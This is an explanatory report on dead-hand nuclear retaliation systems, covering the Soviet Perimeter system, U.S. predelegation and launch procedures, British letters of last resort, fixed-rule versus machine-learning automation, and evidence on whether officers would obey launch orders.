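# Dead-hand nuclear retaliation systems with AI, and how they could press human operators to launch

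## What is a dead-hand system, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A dead-hand system starts or enables nuclear retaliation when the leaders who would order it are dead or out of contact. The nickname originally referred to Perimeter, a Soviet system that Russia inherited. In 2019, two American strategists proposed that the United States build a counterpart using artificial intelligence. Both are meant for a situation in which a first strike has killed a country's leaders and many of its missiles still work, but no survivor has both the authority and the means to launch them.

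Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, meaning retaliation by a country that has already been hit. An attacker that expects devastating retaliation whatever it does has no reason to attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a state could stop a rival from retaliating in three ways. It could find and destroy all the rival's weapons at once, build missile defences good enough to stop those that survive, or disable the networks leaders use to decide on nuclear use and transmit their orders. Governments have put great effort into preventing the destruction of their weapons. The United States spreads its own over silos, submarines and bombers, Russia and China move some of theirs around on trucks, and Britain keeps all of its weapons at sea. But weapons that survive an attack still need a launch order, which may not arrive if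 those networks are disabled.

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that produce an order to use nuclear weapons. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a comparison of the nine nuclear-armed states, describes the American system. Only the president may order nuclear use, and he proves his identity to an officer at the Pentagon with a code from a card. Staff then turn the order into a message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the timing and the codes that unlock the weapons. Four officers in two separate underground capsules normally have to turn keys together to launch a land-based missile.

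A decapitation attack is meant to kill or cut off the person at the top of this chain. The law provides for successors, but Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, doubt that succession would work fast enough. The American line of succession runs from the vice president through two leaders of Congress to the cabinet. A nuclear attack could kill many of these people at once, and probably only a handful of them would be ready to run a nuclear war. If communications failed, recovered and failed again, several people could also each believe that they were in command.

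### Always and never

Designers face a problem that the political scientist Peter Feaver named the "always/never" dilemma. Weapons must always fire on a valid order and never without one. These demands conflict because most devices that serve one weaken the other. For example, a coded lock on a missile stops a rogue crew from firing it, but it also stops a loyal crew if everyone who has the code is dead.

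Feaver and Geers add a third demand, civilian control, which shaped the U.S. system early. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* recounts that President Truman did not want a "dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. In 1948, the National Security Council wrote presidential control into policy. Truman wanted to prevent needless use, but Knight-Boyle finds that defenders of the rule now argue mostly that one person can decide faster than a committee. However, leaving the decision to one person means that an enemy could try to prevent retaliation by killing that person.

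Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the legal authority to order a launch, which very senior leaders hold, from the physical ability to carry it out, which crews hold. A decapitation strike removes the leaders with authority but leaves the crews able to launch. The arrangements below either reconnect authority and ability after such a strike or act before it separates them.

### Ways to retaliate without a leader

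The most direct remedy is launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. The president has minutes to decide, based on sensor reports. Records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, show that the radars the United States installed in the early 1960s gave only about fifteen minutes' notice. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara assured a senator that this was enough time to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. But he disliked the idea. A witness recalled McNamara furiously telling a general that the country would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office.

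Government analysts of the period had already noted the main objection to launch on warning, which is that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, called for removing the option from the war plan because the warning systems were "just not good enough", but his superiors kept it. Under Reagan, a presidential directive rejected any irrevocable reliance on launch on warning but required that Soviet planners remain unsure what the United States would do.

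*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes a slower version. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once ran North America's air defence command, would let the president order a response that waits a few hours. The president could cancel the order if the warning turned out to be false, but if the president died, the forces would carry it out. Winnefeld distinguishes this from a dead hand because the president stays in control. That is true of the original decision, but once the president has given the order, the forces launch unless the president cancels it, and a dead hand also launches by default.

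Under predelegation, the president authorizes chosen commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, and the commander decides at the time whether those conditions hold. Eisenhower approved guidelines in May 1957, and Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published the detailed instructions that followed. They applied only when there was no time or no means to get a decision from the president or a successor. The qualifying attacks included a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad. The permission lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president again.

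Burr points out that the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas, so a Soviet tank offensive into West Germany could have been enough to permit a nuclear response. A commander might therefore have been the first to use nuclear weapons, rather than retaliating for a nuclear attack. Eisenhower, who knew the risk, tightened the wording himself, objected that delegating to a "local commander" would be "getting pretty far out", and wanted only six or seven senior officers to read the text.

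The version for the bomber and missile force survives, with heavy deletions, as the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. One clause requires that a nuclear attack on the United States has occurred, as authenticated by procedures the president had approved, and that it is impossible to communicate with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers. What the commander could do once both conditions were met is still secret. A dead hand needs to establish much the same two facts, confirmed attack and lost contact, that officers were to establish in 1959.

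Under Lyndon Johnson, the instructions provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China in some circumstances if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968, his advisers recommended changes so that the response could be limited to one of the two countries.

It is unclear how long predelegation lasted. Lewis and Tertrais date the broad authority from 1957 to 1968. Feaver and Geers extend it to the Ford administration, with up to seven commanders holding it, and cite a reported plan to revoke at least part of it in 1976. A narrower authority lasted from 1965 to 1992, including the Reagan years. It allowed the commander of the joint American and Canadian air defences to use low-yield defensive weapons over home territory and waters after repeatedly trying to reach civilian leaders. For offensive weapons under Reagan, Feaver and Geers report only that predelegation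 was one of the options debated. Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* said in 1998 that some elements of predelegation still existed. Current policy is not public.

Predelegation costs little, and a human still decides at the time whether to launch. Its weakness comes from the lock problem, because a commander who may have to act after all superiors are dead must already hold everything needed to issue a valid order. Feaver and Geers observe that such a commander could also make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below.

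Britain's solution is a sealed letter that each prime minister writes for each of the four missile submarines. According to Pashby (2026), *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM's nuke orders*, a captain who can no longer reach any military or political authority opens the letter to learn what the prime minister wanted. Lewis and Tertrais date the practice from 1972 and list four options that officials have mentioned in the past: an order to fire, an order not to fire, an instruction to join an ally's command, or permission to do whatever seems most reasonable. In August 2026 the government confirmed that it holds information on the current options but declined to release it.

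In the British system, the prime minister decides in peacetime, perhaps years before an attack and without knowing anything about it. The captain decides whether the time has come to open the safe and, under the fourth option, also decides what to do. The crew can launch the missiles without a coded signal from shore to unlock them. British officials argue that such locks are unnecessary because of the number of people aboard who must act together to launch. The letters are the last backup, since a prime minister may also secretly name up to three ministers as nuclear deputies, who would take over in a set order.

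The United States also built command rockets, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System. A command rocket carries a radio transmitter in place of a warhead and broadcasts the launch order from high above the ground to forces that ordinary networks can no longer reach. Lewis and Tertrais judge the American rockets technically comparable to those in Perimeter. The United States deactivated its rockets in 1991. France has a simpler system for the same purpose, with antennas that trucks would disperse and balloons would lift. These systems restore communications but don't solve the problem of a missing president, because somebody with authority still has to decide to give the launch order.

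A dead hand monitors for signs of attack and checks whether the leadership is still in contact. If the leadership is silent, the system either gives surviving officers the power to launch or launches by itself. Leaders decide when they build the system and again when they switch it on. Whether anyone decides later depends on the design. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, treat dead hands as what a preference for "always" can lead to in extreme cases. They reserve the name "Dead Hand" for a fully automatic Soviet concept that was never put into service, and object to its use for Perimeter, in which a person remains part of the launch decision. Common usage covers both, so writers who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether Russia "has a dead hand".

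### Four jobs that a machine can take over

Calling a system "automated" explains little without specifying which job the machine does. The four jobs that matter are detecting an attack, sending an order, transferring the authority to launch, and launching.

| Arrangement | Detecting | Sending the order | Transferring authority | Launching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Sensors report, officers assess | People, over electronic networks | None; the president keeps it | Crews |
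| Predelegation | Officers confirm the attack | The commander | Written in advance; the commander judges when it applies | Crews |
| Letters of last resort | The captain judges from silence and other signs | No new order | The letter | The captain and crew |
| Command rockets | No part | Machine, once a person starts it | None | Crews |
| Dead hand with a human step | Machine | Machine, after officers act | Machine, when its conditions hold | Crews or machine |
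| Fully automatic dead hand | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Automated detection, which every launch-on-warning posture depends on, is ordinary, and so is an automated relay for orders. Automated transfer of authority is the odd one because it can look harmless. A machine that releases launch codes to a junior officer has not fired anything, and a government could truthfully report that a human remains in the loop. Yet the political decision to go to war has passed to someone who did not hold it a minute earlier, because a machine determined that everyone above is gone. Predelegation and the letters also transfer authority in advance, but in those cases a person judges that the moment to use it has arrived.

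### Fixed rules and machine learning

Any of these jobs can run on fixed rules, machine learning, or a mix of the two. With fixed rules, engineers write down the conditions. Lewis and Tertrais give three for Perimeter: somebody has activated the system, nuclear weapons have detonated on Russian territory, and all contact with the leadership has been lost. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, only one of which permits a launch, and a reviewer can check all eight by hand. The sensors may still be wrong, and the rule will apply to any event that satisfies it, including one its designers never imagined, but everybody can know the rule beforehand.

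In machine learning, engineers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and usually nobody can work it out from the numbers afterwards. The program typically outputs a score, such as 0.93 for "attack". Its appeal is that it can weigh thousands of faint signals that no engineer could combine by hand. But the only nuclear attacks in history are the two on Japan in 1945, each by a single bomber, so the examples of a modern missile attack have to come from simulations and exercises. How the program would behave in a real attack depends on how closely those resemble it, which can only be guessed.

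Learning does not remove the always/never dilemma either, because somebody must still choose the score at which the system treats an attack as real. Lowering that score makes the system miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms.

Russia's Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, often comes up in discussions of dead-hand systems because it steers itself. Its autonomy begins after launch, however, and people have never called an ordinary ballistic missile a dead hand, though it also finds its target with no one at the controls. Poseidon would become part of a dead-hand system only if Russia programmed it to launch, or to attack from a waiting position, in response to losing contact with the leadership.

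## How did the Soviet Perimeter system work, and where did humans decide?

Perimeter grew out of a Soviet decision to retaliate after an attack rather than strike before one. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, traces the decision to the second half of the 1960s, when rival missile designers were fighting over which weapons to build. A high-level commission recommended a "deep second strike", in which missiles would survive an attack in hardened silos and then launch. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most of those silos. The Soviet Union also had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders time to consider a launch on warning.

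The normal procedure had two steps. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for such an order. This probably took a conference call between the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the military's highest command body. Because the preliminary command launched nothing, the leaders could send it on a fairly uncertain warning. They would then wait for confirmation, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before deciding whether to launch. Podvig adds that they might not have responded to a single explosion, presuming it was an accident.

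Perimeter was for the case in which the leaders managed the first step and died before the second.

### From the switch to the rockets

*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), a Wired article, gives the fullest public account of the sequence. It draws heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who worked on the system. Other accounts agree on the outline but differ on details, some of them important.

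In Thompson's account, the system lay mostly dormant until a high official switched it on during a crisis. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 reference book that Podvig edited, describes this step as an authorisation from the supreme commander to a central or reserve command post, probably given together with the preliminary command. According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), the General Staff normally withheld part of the unlock codes from lower ranks, and it activated the system by sending that part to a special radio station near Moscow. The station could then produce a valid launch order without any further decision from the leaders, even if they had died.

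Once active, the system monitored a network of sensors for signs of nuclear explosions. Thompson lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors, and two Soviet officials also mentioned light sensors. Using several kinds of sensor guards against some false readings. For example, an earthquake shakes the ground but produces no flash or radiation.

The system also checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If sensors had registered an explosion but the links were intact, it waited between 15 minutes and an hour, according to Thompson. If there were no further signs of attack in that time, the system was designed to assume that officials who could order retaliation were still alive, and it shut down. If the links failed, it was designed to assume that no such officials were left.

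Thompson writes that the system then passed the power to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal layers of command. This might have been a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old officer just out of the academy. David Hoffman, a journalist and author of the late Cold War history *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. Their checklist had the same three conditions that Lewis and Tertrais list, and if all three were met, the officers had the power to launch.

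Their order would have gone to command rockets, not directly to the nuclear missiles. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the rockets would have flown over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, continuously broadcasting the launch order and authorising codes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers could probably also receive the signal, directly or through relay stations.

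### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual in them. Blair, a former American missile launch officer turned researcher, later learned from Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter that the two launches had been a rehearsal of the system. American officials confirmed key details.

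In Blair's reconstruction, the General Staff worked from a simulated war room in Leningrad and sent the activating message to the radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket, a converted SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site. Once in space, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18, one of the heavy missiles that carried much of the Soviet arsenal. The SS-18 left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast.

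The test showed that a radio station could send an order through a rocket to a missile in its silo. It revealed little about Perimeter's dead-hand function, which depends on detecting nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership, because neither had occurred. Blair does not describe any sensor triggering the sequence. The system went into service in 1985.

### How automatic was it?

Much of the testimony on this question comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former Soviet officers, weapons designers and officials around the end of the Cold War. The witnesses differ in what they said and how they knew it.

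| Witness | Connection to the system | Account of its automation |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute; said he and his staff designed the sensor trigger | The chief of the General Staff rejected the trigger, and it never came into being |
| Varfolomei Korobushin | General responsible for the missile forces' control systems | The system exists, needs nobody to push a button, and stays off except in a crisis |
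| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff officer who wrote nuclear doctrine | Command rockets exist, but the military rejected automatic retaliation as too dangerous |
| Valery Yarynich | Colonel and communications specialist who worked on Perimeter in 1984 | Officers in the bunker are able to launch but need not |
| Bruce Blair | American researcher who interviewed designers and operators | A small team performs mechanical steps, and machines do the rest |
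| David Hoffman | American journalist who drew on Yarynich and on Soviet papers | Planners drew up a fully automatic version and dropped it |

Korobushin and Surikov, both in a position to know, contradict each other most directly. In December 1992, Korobushin told the interviewers that Russia had a system in place "right now" that would launch all its remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre were gone. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would set off the command rockets. Asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system by accident, he replied only that it was switched off.

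Nine months later, Surikov said that he had designed that trigger. His director and the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, turned it down. Surikov said that General Korobushin had advised Akhromeev to reject it.

Surikov's version is more believable on this point because an engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. Korobushin had a reason to make the system sound unstoppable, since he was arguing that an American plan to target the Soviet leadership would have been futile. He may also have meant only that nobody had to press anything at the missile silos, which fits the other accounts, and not that the bunker was empty. The record of his interview is a summary from notes, so its wording can't settle which he meant.

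Hines and colleagues recorded an interview with Danilevich four days after they met Korobushin. He first described rockets that would launch after a massive hit and signal "the automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons". The interviewer pointed out that in the American rocket system a person had to push a button, and Danilevich agreed. Asked later about systems that would retaliate if the leadership and its command centres were destroyed, he replied that "automation is automation", that such a system could start a war by accident, and that the military had rejected the idea. His two answers seem contradictory unless the first was about sending the order and the second was about deciding to give it. Danilevich's field was doctrine, however, and he did not claim to have worked on the equipment.

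*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) left open whether the automatic mechanism ever became operational, though several interviewees said it had. Soviet documents that Podvig cites now weigh against their accounts. In the 1980s, planners discussed an automatic mode that the leadership would activate in a period of threat, notifying the adversary that it had done so. The proposal did not win enough support among the leaders, and the command system never operated that way.

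*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes the original plan in more detail. Once someone had activated the system, it would launch the command rockets after a set time unless it received an order to stop. The system Thompson describes would instead shut down if time passed quietly. The original plan would have let leaders cancel the launch after a false alarm, but the military rejected it because the order to stop might fail, and a false alarm would then have led to a real attack.

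The agreement among sources that a fully automatic version existed only on paper is fairly strong, but weaker than their number suggests, because Thompson and Hoffman both relied on Yarynich, and the 2001 chapter draws on both Yarynich and Blair. Surikov and Danilevich reached the same conclusion from other parts of the Soviet system.

Accounts differ on how much discretion the team in the bunker had. Blair wrote that the team had only "certain mechanical procedures" to carry out. Yarynich insisted that they had a choice: if there were explosions and all communications had failed, they "can—I would like to underline can—launch". A diagram of the system would not settle the question, because the equipment could be the same whether the team had to turn the keys when a light came on or could debate whether to turn them. The team's orders and training would settle it, but nobody has published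 those. Podvig concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, but that how much freedom the operators had is unknown.

Yarynich had the most direct knowledge of the finished system, and he acknowledged the limits of what he knew. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), he proved that a radio signal could get out of a command post that crews were blasting into a mountain, and his superiors then assigned him to fix Perimeter, a troubled and "partially automatic" project. Thompson suggested to him that a soldier alone underground, with sensors going off and a checklist in front of him, would simply launch. Yarynich replied that he could not say what he himself would do. In Hoffman's book, cited in Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, Yarynich called the bunker crew a "last layer of sanity", while Hoffman thought that a well-drilled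 crew would naturally push the button.

### What the system was for

Perimeter's most obvious purpose was to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. Hoffman writes that Soviet fear of such a strike grew after President Carter signed a directive in 1980 that made the Soviet leadership a target. According to Pentagon officials he cites, Washington leaked that part on purpose. At the end of 1983, NATO began deploying the Pershing II, an American missile, in West Germany. The Kremlin feared that it could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. Thompson estimates 10 to 15 minutes from detection to impact.

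These events cannot have been the origin of Perimeter, because Hoffman's book dates the start of its development to 1974, nine years before the first Pershing II arrived. The original reason was probably the plan to ride out an attack, which depended on an order reaching the missiles afterwards. The American moves would have made the project more urgent.

Yarynich told Thompson that Perimeter had another purpose: "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders would have welcomed this. In a 1972 exercise, officers briefed Leonid Brezhnev on a hypothetical American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens. Burr and Savranskaya report that when the officers asked him to push a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads, he trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was "definitely an exercise". Hoffman writes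 that with Perimeter, a leader with a few minutes to act could pass the decision to somebody else instead of pressing the button himself.

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, both told Thompson that the Soviets built Perimeter to restrain themselves. A leader who sees a possible attack on radar and believes that waiting will cost him the ability to retaliate has a reason to fire at once. If he knows that retaliation will happen even if he dies, he no longer has that reason. He can switch Perimeter on and wait. If the signal was a false alarm, such as a flock of geese, the system stands down. If it was an attack, there will be explosions at home, which are much easier to confirm than launches on another continent. Zheleznyakov said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". The worry about false alarms was reasonable, since in September 1983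 Soviet satellites reported several American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false.

Podvig's account of Soviet procedure supports part of this. The leaders planned to wait for explosions before retaliating, and he argues that their forces were not under pressure to "use them or lose them". But on his account, the Soviet Union had adopted this policy years before Perimeter existed, so the system would have helped leaders keep to the policy but did not create it.

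Other insiders recalled that the military did not want to wait for American warheads to land before launching. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that the control systems were designed mainly to allow a launch as soon as sensors detected an attack, and he believed they had achieved this. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed, and a decision made in Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Surikov went further, telling them that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first if an American attack looked imminent, because the best-informed leaders did not trust their own communications, launch systems or missiles to work after an American strike. Danilevich denied that the General Staff had ever seriously considered a first strike.

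If Surikov was right about that distrust, the restraint argument is weaker, because a leader who doubts that the system will work has as much reason to fire early as before. Nobody has reported a crisis in which a Soviet leader switched Perimeter on and waited, so the argument rests on what two insiders said the designers intended. Both had an interest in presenting a doomsday system as a safety measure, though that does not make them wrong.

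The restraint argument would also explain why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret, since the system could calm Soviet leaders without the Americans knowing about it, but couldn't deter the Americans unless they knew. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it, and neither had the chief Soviet arms negotiator of the time. A simpler explanation, which Thompson also mentions, is that the Soviets feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system. Hoffman suspects this too but admits he has no proof. The planners who wanted to notify the adversary when the automatic mode came on clearly had deterrence in mind, but they lost the argument.

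### What is known about it now

Perimeter still exists, and Russia has modernised it. According to the 2001 chapter, newer command rockets based on the mobile SS-25 missile had replaced the earlier types. Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the missile forces, told the Russian weekly Zvezda that the system was working and had been improved. He was less confident about what it could achieve, since it could launch only missiles that had survived the first strike. Former president Dmitry Medvedev publicly invoked the Dead Hand in 2025.

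In September 2026, The Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published a joint investigation of a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Retaliatory Strike System* (Esina, 2026), an article in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, summarised the evidence. Procurement records from 2018 to 2024 showed large quantities of building materials going to the site, officially called "object 1335". Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar, took this as a sign that Russia was worried about growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian military lecturer, linked the added protection to the bunker-busting bombs the United States had used in Iran.

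Russia never deactivated the Dead Hand, according to Podvig (2026) in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, so he rejects the many reports that it was "reactivated". He accepts that Russia has recently completed a major upgrade of the bunker, but finds no sign that the basic principles of command have changed. He doesn't consider the work paranoid, since any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack. Alexander Kazakov, a Russian commentator with no government post, made the same point about reactivation to the Russian press. Belkin (2026), in *Expert Kazakov*, a report for the state broadcaster's news site, quotes him as saying that Perimeter works around the clock all year. This need not conflict with Korobushin's statement that it is off except in a crisis. Crews can keep the bunker, radios and rockets ready at all times while the leadership holds the authority to retaliate until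 somebody transfers it.

Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, writes that one of Perimeter's developers says the modernised system can proceed without a final human decision once someone has activated it in the relevant mode. Mikhail Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of the Russian government and founded the Dossier Center. If true, this would change where humans decide, but the claim rests on a single developer. It has some plausibility because the mode closely resembles one that Soviet leaders considered and declined in the 1980s, and modern equipment would make it easier to build. Procurement records for building materials can show that a bunker has grown, but not what its computers do. Even if the capability exists, Russia may have no plan to use it.

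There is no comparable evidence that Perimeter uses machine learning. The detailed accounts of its logic, from Blair's in 1993 to Podvig's in 2025, all describe fixed conditions, but they also all describe equipment from the Soviet period or soon after. When Thompson asked in 2009 what the officer in the bunker would press, Yarynich was no longer sure. He said it might by then have been a key or some other kind of switch, because the Russians kept upgrading the system.

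## Would officers carry out an order to launch?

Yarynich could not say whether he would have pressed the button in Perimeter's bunker, and the same doubt applies to the officers who would handle an ordinary launch order. Launch compliance means that the people who receive a valid order carry it out. Retaliation depends on it as much as on surviving missiles and working radios. A government worried about refusal can try to make its officers more obedient or reduce the number who have to obey. The United States and Russia have each done some of both.

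### From the president to the missile crew

The crews watching the satellites and radars are the first people who can influence an American retaliation. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that they have three minutes after the first sensor reports arrive to assess whether North America is under attack. They can't veto a launch, but if they judge an alarm false, the president may never hear about it.

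If the alarm looks real, the president joins an emergency call with his advisers. The head of Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, briefs him on the options, sometimes in as little as 30 seconds, and he may then have six minutes or less to decide. The advisers can argue with him, but none, including the defence secretary, can overrule him. Blair reports that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, key advisers were often not reached in time, and that sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on the call.

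Once the president has chosen, officers in a Pentagon war room check his identity code and send the order, which takes a couple of minutes. The senior officer on duty there is normally a colonel. Knight-Boyle argues that stopping an unlawful order depends on these officers and the head of Strategic Command because they, unlike the launch crews, can see the warning data. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led Strategic Command, told her he could not imagine the officers simply agreeing if a president called out of the blue. He said they would have to ask what was happening and why.

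Blair is less reassured, because the war room normally sends the order straight to the crews at the same moment as it reaches Strategic Command. Strategic Command's commander could try to cancel the order, but Blair thinks the cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late. Kehler was also describing a president who wants to start a nuclear war unprompted, when officers would have time to ask questions. If missiles appeared to be on their way, officers would have little time and much less reason to doubt the president.

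Senior officials have twice tried to add an informal check. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour and told officers to consult him or the secretary of state before acting on a nuclear order. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior officer, gave a similar instruction near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle points out that nobody in the launch chain would have had to follow either man's instruction.

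The crews have the last chance to stop the order. They compare a code in the message with one in their safe, and if the two match, they assume the order came from the president, but they don't learn why he gave it. Crews in the underground capsules need little more than a minute to finish their checklist, and as many as 400 missiles could be in flight within five minutes of the president's decision.

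Submarines and bombers allow more delay. A submarine launch reportedly requires four people, including the captain, and takes about 15 minutes. Blair writes that the submarines would surface to confirm that the order was valid if nobody had raised the alert level beforehand. Bombers on full alert would need about eight hours to get near their targets.

### Through the Russian General Staff

In the Soviet procedure Podvig describes, an alarm from a satellite or radar centre passed through the command posts of the early-warning army and the air defence forces before reaching the General Staff. Officers at each level could add their own assessment, although some alarms were apparently forwarded automatically. The duty officer at the General Staff then set up the conference call on which the leaders could agree to send the preliminary command. Podvig thinks the general secretary almost certainly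 could not order a launch alone, so the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff might have been able to block one.

The wait for explosions then gave the leaders another chance to stop. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has also allowed the use of nuclear weapons in response to reliable data that missiles are on their way. This could remove that chance, although Podvig doubts that the basic procedure has changed.

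*Strategic Command and Control*, an undated Federation of American Scientists account of the system in the 1990s, describes the generals as much more independent. In this account, the General Staff holds the unlock and launch codes and can start an attack with or without the politicians' permission. This is hard to reconcile with Podvig's account, in which nothing can launch until the national leadership authorises the preliminary command. Podvig's account is much more recent and cites its evidence point by point, but neither is based on published operating procedures.

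The Federation of American Scientists also describes two ways the General Staff can launch. It can send the codes to the crews, who then launch the missiles, or it can launch land-based missiles remotely from command centres near Moscow and elsewhere. Remote launch bypasses the missile crews, so their refusal would not stop it. Perimeter's command rockets also bypass the crews for missiles in silos. To stop either kind of launch, somebody at a command post would have to refuse.

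### Making sure that somebody turns the keys

The U.S. Air Force calls the "always" side of the always/never dilemma "positive control" and the "never" side "nuclear surety", according to *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese, an Air Force public affairs writer.

Under the Personnel Reliability Program, monitors check the mental, physical and personal fitness of everyone with access to nuclear weapons. Wiese writes that the program weeds out people who might launch without an order, and also those "less likely to turn keys when ordered". Vitello (2011), in *Midshipman, Then Pacifist*, reports that on a psychological exam, the Navy asked Michael Izbicki, who graduated near the top of his Naval Academy class in 2008, whether he would launch a nuclear missile if ordered. The question changed his life, and he eventually left the Navy as a pacifist.

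Drills turn the launch procedure into a habit. According to the National Park Service, Minuteman crews at Ellsworth Air Force Base trained in a simulator once or twice a month. Those who scored below four out of five on an evaluation received more training. Wiese describes a similar monthly routine for more recent crews, with three days each on war orders, the weapon system and codes. An online essay, *The duty to disobey (an order to conduct an unlawful nuclear strike)*, goes further, claiming without a source that the United States runs drills which crews cannot tell from a real launch and removes anyone who fails to fire.

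The two-person rule makes refusal easier. Both officers in a capsule have to turn their keys at the same time. The switches in one Minuteman capsule were 12 feet apart so that nobody could reach both, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*. The rule is meant to stop one officer from launching alone, but it also lets either officer keep the crew from launching by not turning a key.

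The Air Force makes up for this with spare crews. Five crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and votes from any two of them are enough to launch. Knight-Boyle notes that six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. Several crews can also override one that tries to block an authorised launch. If every crew were compromised, an aircraft with its own launch equipment could fire the missiles by radio.

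### What is known about refusal

Stanislav Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war in 1983, had received no order to launch. He was the officer in charge at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites. On the night of 26 September, a computer there reported one American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellites' visual images did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported a false alarm. By his own account, he thought a surprise attack unlikely and expected a real one to involve far more missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and might be unreliable. Investigators reportedly concluded that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

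Petrov controlled neither the missiles nor the alarm, which had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff. Podvig finds no evidence that officers there were preparing to treat it as an attack. He thinks they would probably have recognised the error without Petrov's report, and that at most they could have had the preliminary command sent, which would not have launched anything. Petrov resisted automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but that is different from refusing an order.

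Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War, began training as a missile launch officer in 1973. He told Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) that he was satisfied with the checks on the crews but heard nothing about any check on the president. After class he asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing. Hering never refused an order. He wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience".

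The Air Force pulled him out of training about six days before graduation. When his superiors told him that he had no need to know the answer, he replied that he did, "because I am a human being". He appealed for two years and lost, which ended his career, and he became a truck driver. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), he later said that he would ask the question again, but also that perhaps he had not been "a good match" for the job. His case is evidence about how the Air Force selected launch officers. He had promised to launch, and it removed him because he wanted to know whether the order would be lawful.

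Surveys give a rough idea of how many American troops might refuse. The Conversation's *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025) reports a poll of 818 active-duty personnel by the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Only 9 percent said they would obey any order. However, when asked about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 percent of those who got this question first said they would obey. The figure was 56 percent among those first asked about the duty to disobey unlawful orders.

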